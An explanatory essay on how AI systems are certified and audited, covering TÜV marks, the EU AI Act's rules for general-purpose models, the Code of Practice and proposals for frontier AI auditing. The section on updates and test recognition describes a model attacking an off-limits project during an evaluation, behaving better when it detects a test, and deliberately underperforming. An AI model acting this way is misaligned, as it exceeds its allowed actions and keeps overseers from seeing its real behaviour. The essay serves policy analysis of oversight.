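In 2023, TÜV companies founded TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture to develop methods for testing AI. One early product was the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that helps companies work out their system's risk class under the Act. TÜV SÜD (2025) offers the tool on its own website.

Individual companies meanwhile introduced their own marks. TÜV SÜD created one for AI that falls outside the Act's strict requirements. Its first uses included energy-saving automatic sliding doors and autonomous transport vehicles. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out the public requirements for another seal, "tested AI application". The inspector first checks that the product is an AI system and involves no prohibited practice, then examines matters such as transparency.

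These AI marks have had different criteria and cover different kinds of system. Every car in Germany must meet the same roadworthiness rules whichever company inspects it, so a customer who knows TÜV from the car test could easily take all the AI marks for the same thing.

### The joint programme

TÜV-Verband announced a common certificate on 7 September 2026, in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) described it as help for people unsure whether they can safely give an AI sensitive data and whether its answers are right. Ten days later, TÜV AUSTRIA said in its own release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), that companies could already get a certificate from TRUSTIFAI.

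The heads of the TÜV organisations presented the joint programme at a conference in Berlin on 26 November. Regular operation is due to begin in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV AI.Lab developed the procedures, which come in three modules. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes them:

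- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk categories.
- **AI Risk Coverage** deals with the risks of a particular use. Inspectors read the provider's documents and make on-site checks to see how it limits those risks.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

Companies can choose each module separately, and the amount of evidence they must supply depends on the use and its risks, according to the announcement published in the IT magazine *manage it*. This keeps the cost down for a harmless application. It also means that a system can have a TÜV certificate without TÜV having tested how it behaves, since only one of the three modules, AI Assurance, is described as including such tests. Hesse sensibly argues that a certificate has to show what the inspectors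 checked.

The three participants in the pilot phase were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege. The police are the most interesting case because, under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems for law enforcement assess their own products. A voluntary certificate could therefore be the only outside check on such a system before it is used.

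TÜV-Verband called the pilots a success, but as of early December 2026 no results appear to be public, including test scores, defects found or changes the participants had to make. The full criteria don't appear to be public either, and the final version is still supposed to incorporate experience from the pilots. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how large the test samples are, who selects the properties to be tested, or what score counts as a pass. TÜV AUSTRIA has been more open about its method, but not about its results.

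TÜV-Verband cited a survey it had commissioned from the polling firm forsa as evidence that people want independent checks. Of 1,009 people aged 16 and over, 73 per cent considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Fifty-five per cent said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check AI for safety, while 6 per cent said they would most trust the manufacturers. Ninety per cent saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess.

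The sample was representative, and the gap between 55 and 6 per cent is too wide to be due to chance. So there is probably demand, though the trade association of the companies that would meet it paid for the survey. An opinion poll cannot show whether certified systems cause less harm. For that, somebody would have to compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones after some time in use, much as the Gujarat researchers compared two groups of factories.

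### What the certificates do not cover

None of these voluntary certificates replaces a conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. Schweighofer and colleagues state that Trusted AI is neither an accredited scheme nor the work of a notified body under the Act. They expect their approach to meet the coming European standards, but only compliance with harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity.

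TÜV SÜD also sells an "Attestation of Conformity" for AI systems, which it says neither replaces the EU declaration of conformity nor entitles a manufacturer to affix the CE marking. The attestation may still help a company find gaps in its documentation before the legal deadlines.

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are also easy to misread, because they cover the organisation and contain no finding about how any particular AI system performs. This international standard describes a management system for AI, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its procedures. A company could meet it and still sell a scratch detector that gets every red part wrong. Schweighofer and colleagues nevertheless consider such a management system necessary, since a test result gives little indication of how the company will handle the next version.

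Their own method works best for a product like the scratch detector, which has one task, a known range of inputs and answers that somebody can mark right or wrong. A general-purpose model has no fixed domain from which to draw a random sample, so the figure of 299 tests is meaningless for it. Schweighofer and colleagues leave assessing models without a specific intended use to future work.

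## Whether inspection fits frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems that have a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write code, answer medical questions and operate other software. Negotiators agreed on separate rules for these models in December 2023. No notified body examines a general-purpose model, and the model gets no CE marking.

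### Duties without an inspector

The Act's nearest category to a frontier model is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is therefore above the threshold:

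6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold resembles the hazard score for boilers but is a weaker guide to danger. Volume times pressure reflects how much energy a boiler releases when it bursts. The number of operations only shows how much computing went into a model, and a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

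The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises and enforces them, according to Bundesnetzagentur's overview of EU governance. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to restrict or recall the model. These market surveillance powers don't guarantee that any outsider examines a model before release.

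The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A signatory may skip the independent tests if its model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must also give independent evaluators free access for further testing, again with an exception for models similar to safe ones.

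The company picks the evaluators and judges whether they are qualified, whereas a public authority designates a notified body. The exception for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and find none is also awkward, because a shortage of good evaluators makes it easier to release a model without one.

### What the TÜV organisations propose

In September 2026, the TÜV organisations asked for a compulsory check of language models before release, arguing that involving testers only during development is not enough (*TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). A few days later, TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of especially powerful models, run by public authorities or by independent testing organisations under a public mandate. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to recent security incidents. The association also wanted more resources for the AI Office and for Germany's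 AI Security Institute, whose creation it had welcomed in June.

TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab then published a white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. According to *Frontier-KI*, a 3 November summary in the magazine *manage it*, the two organisations want evaluations during development, before release and in operation. Evaluators would consider a model's capabilities, safeguards and conditions of use together. Where a company uses the model in an industrial plant, a vehicle or the power supply, independent inspectors who know that sector would take part. The magazine stresses that this is a political demand and that no such general duty exists.

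The November version is better than a single test before release, because a model's risks depend heavily on what people later connect it to. It also gives the TÜV companies a job they are plausibly good at. A chemical plant inspector knows what happens when a controller opens the wrong valve, whether a person or an AI agent gave the command.

The TÜV companies would also profit from inspecting frontier models. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists tests of general-purpose models among the matters on which TÜV-Verband wants clear rules.

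### Auditing the company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that testing a model is too narrow, because an accurate audit of the model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Auditors may examine the public product while staff use a riskier internal version. The model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out in small steps once it has tools. The company may also protect its public interface well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a thief can copy them and run the model without safeguards.

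They therefore want auditors to examine the models, the computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
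| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under test is the one customers use, but a determined fraud could still succeed. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon.

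The cost figures are rough estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and one works for UL Solutions, an American product tester, so they have an interest in this market, much as TÜV-Verband does.

A more modest design checks a company against its own promises. By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its framework. The simplest version is an occasional review by a large accounting firm, based on public documents and organisation charts. In the most thorough version, the accounting firm and technical experts review the company every twelve months, inspecting systems and interviewing staff, and the company delays certain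 releases until it complies in key areas. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to third-party compliance reviews.

A compliance review checks only whether a company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the quality of the framework to a separate "adequacy review". A company with a weak framework could therefore pass a compliance review more easily than one with a strict framework.

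Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American audit regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts, to examine who should do the auditing. Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm was great, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies developed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and a public authority supervised them.

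Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals, while private firms under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that don't need that access. Their comparison describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Aviation is also an imperfect model. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much itself.

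The developers want a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Assessors can repeat a company's tests, apply their own methods or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance on biological weapons. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve them, as a client would with a consultant. A notified body has more power, because it can keep a boiler off the market by refusing to certify it.

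### The inspection chain compared

The table sets each link of the chain for a category IV boiler beside what the EU had for frontier models in December 2026.

| Link | Boiler | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Essential safety requirements | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Detailed standard | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice and the company's own framework |
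| Check before sale | Notified body, always | Company, plus outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Approval of the inspector | Public designation, usually after accreditation | Company judges the evaluator's qualifications |
| Result | Certificate and CE marking | Report to the AI Office under the Code |
| Later changes | Further approval if they may affect compliance | Company updates its assessment |
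| Public enforcement | National market surveillance | AI Office |

The standard and the inspector are the weakest parts of TÜV-style inspection when it is applied to frontier models. TÜV-Verband's proposal would mainly strengthen the check before sale, which depends on both.

### No agreed pass mark

An inspector who pumps the 500-litre boiler up to 14.3 bar knows what counts as a pass, but there is no agreed limit on how much help with a cyberattack a model may give. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for such evaluations are lacking, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Scores can also be hard to interpret, because a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may be able to help build a weapon, or may just know a lot of microbiology.

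The history of the TÜV organisations suggests that inspectors don't need to wait for a standard. Isambert found wedged safety valves in Mannheim without having a standard to work from. An auditor could find similar faults at an AI company, such as a safeguard that appears in the documents but doesn't work in the product.

This is a good reason to start early, and compliance reviews could start with the frameworks companies already have. But boiler inspectors could also learn from explosions, while the gravest risks of frontier models have led to hardly any accidents that would show which test results predict harm. Homewood and colleagues also point out that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so standards can fall across all of them at once. For now, an auditor can report which faults turned up and what the tests covered, but a "safe" seal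 would be misleading because there is no established pass mark.

### No domain to sample

A run of 299 tests without a failure rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 only if the tests are drawn at random from a defined domain. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and attackers look for requests that no tester tried. Rare failures also add up at scale. If a model handled 100 million requests a day and failed dangerously on one in a million, it would fail dangerously 100 times a day.

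One reply is that inspectors can test for particular dangers instead of measuring how the model handles the average request. For example, they can test whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw, using a version without safeguards to see the worst it can do. If it fails even then, the company has decent evidence that the danger is low. A single successful attack also proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, even if the tests aren't a representative sample.

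Test results are harder to interpret when the tester finds nothing. In an example AAL-1 finding from Brundage and colleagues, auditors tested a system through an interface for three weeks and saw no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but a more skilled team might have found such evidence with another week of testing. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

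The TÜV white paper's sector inspectors could partly solve this problem. Once a company uses a model to schedule maintenance in a power station, someone can list the inputs, the permitted actions and the consequences of a mistake, and the statistical methods from TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme become more useful. But inspecting that use does nothing to stop someone else from using the same model to attack a power station, so sector inspection can only supplement tests of the model itself.

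### Updates, and models that recognise tests

A provider can change a product's behaviour without changing the model, for example by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues think audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" helps only if somebody decides which of these changes count.

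Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor everyday behaviour automatically. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. Annual audits of slow-moving matters are reasonable, since financial auditors don't recheck every invoice each night either. Automatic monitoring is less mature. According to Brundage and colleagues, third-party assessments of frontier models were still one-off snapshots in December 2025.

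A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hacking task, and the model attacks a software project that was off limits. A newer version attacks less often in the same scenario but more often remarks that the scenario looks like a test.

The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer version has become better behaved or behaved well because it recognised the test. PIP knew when the auditors were coming because TÜV Rheinland announced its visits. A model may be able to infer from the scenario that it is being tested, so even an unannounced test could fail to show its normal behaviour.

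A model that recognises a test may not behave worse outside it, and auditors can look beyond the attack rate. They can read the model's written reasoning, examine its internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance, and compare test results with records of ordinary use. These methods all require more access than the public interface provides, so test recognition strengthens the case for deep access. Testing a model also carries a danger that boiler inspectors rarely face, because a model with internet access could act on systems outside the laboratory.

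### Skill, access and independence

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in late 2025 had the same access to models as ordinary customers. Participation was voluntary, contracts were confidential, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few organisations can carry out these evaluations rigorously and securely.

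Accreditation alone would not fix this. A TÜV company has experience with audit procedures, conflicts of interest and certificates, but TÜV AUSTRIA's published method covers only supervised learning. An AI evaluation group such as METR knows how to test frontier models but has little of that auditing experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, with an accreditation programme and a supervisory body to oversee the auditors. That could combine the two kinds of skill, though auditors would compete for the same few experts, a problem similar to the shortage of notified bodies for the AI Act.

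Governments have the authority to demand access, but they also need staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, and many states have far fewer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

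Companies object that outside auditors create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and devices, with a log of every file they open. Secure computing environments, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, are less ready, because trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used only small models outside production. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of giving assessors the minimum necessary information is sensible security practice, but it becomes a problem if the company alone decides what is necessary.

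If frontier AI developers hired and paid their own auditors, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland, the arrangement could compromise the auditors' independence. There are so few developers that losing one as a client could ruin an auditor. Brundage and colleagues require payment from another source only at AAL-3. TÜV-Verband's "public mandate" could solve the problem at lower levels if the authority also chose and paid the tester.

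### Voluntary audits in the United States

Some leading US developers have voluntarily begun to let outsiders check their safety work. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A rival has expertise that many auditors lack, but it may be lenient because its own systems will be assessed in return.

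Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body similar to the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have the final say on the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Compulsory accreditation might delay small specialist groups, a problem because so few exist, but without it a developer could hire a lenient newcomer. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing even after the reforms that followed the Enron scandal.

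The case for relying on the companies is that their own teams know the systems in depth, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and that internal tests can stop a release. For example, a developer could cancel a launch without a notified body's involvement if its own tests showed that the model deceived users too often.

But that developer wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and a competitor with the same results could still release its model. One cancelled launch is also weak evidence about the models that passed. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the developer's tests and read the records behind its approvals.
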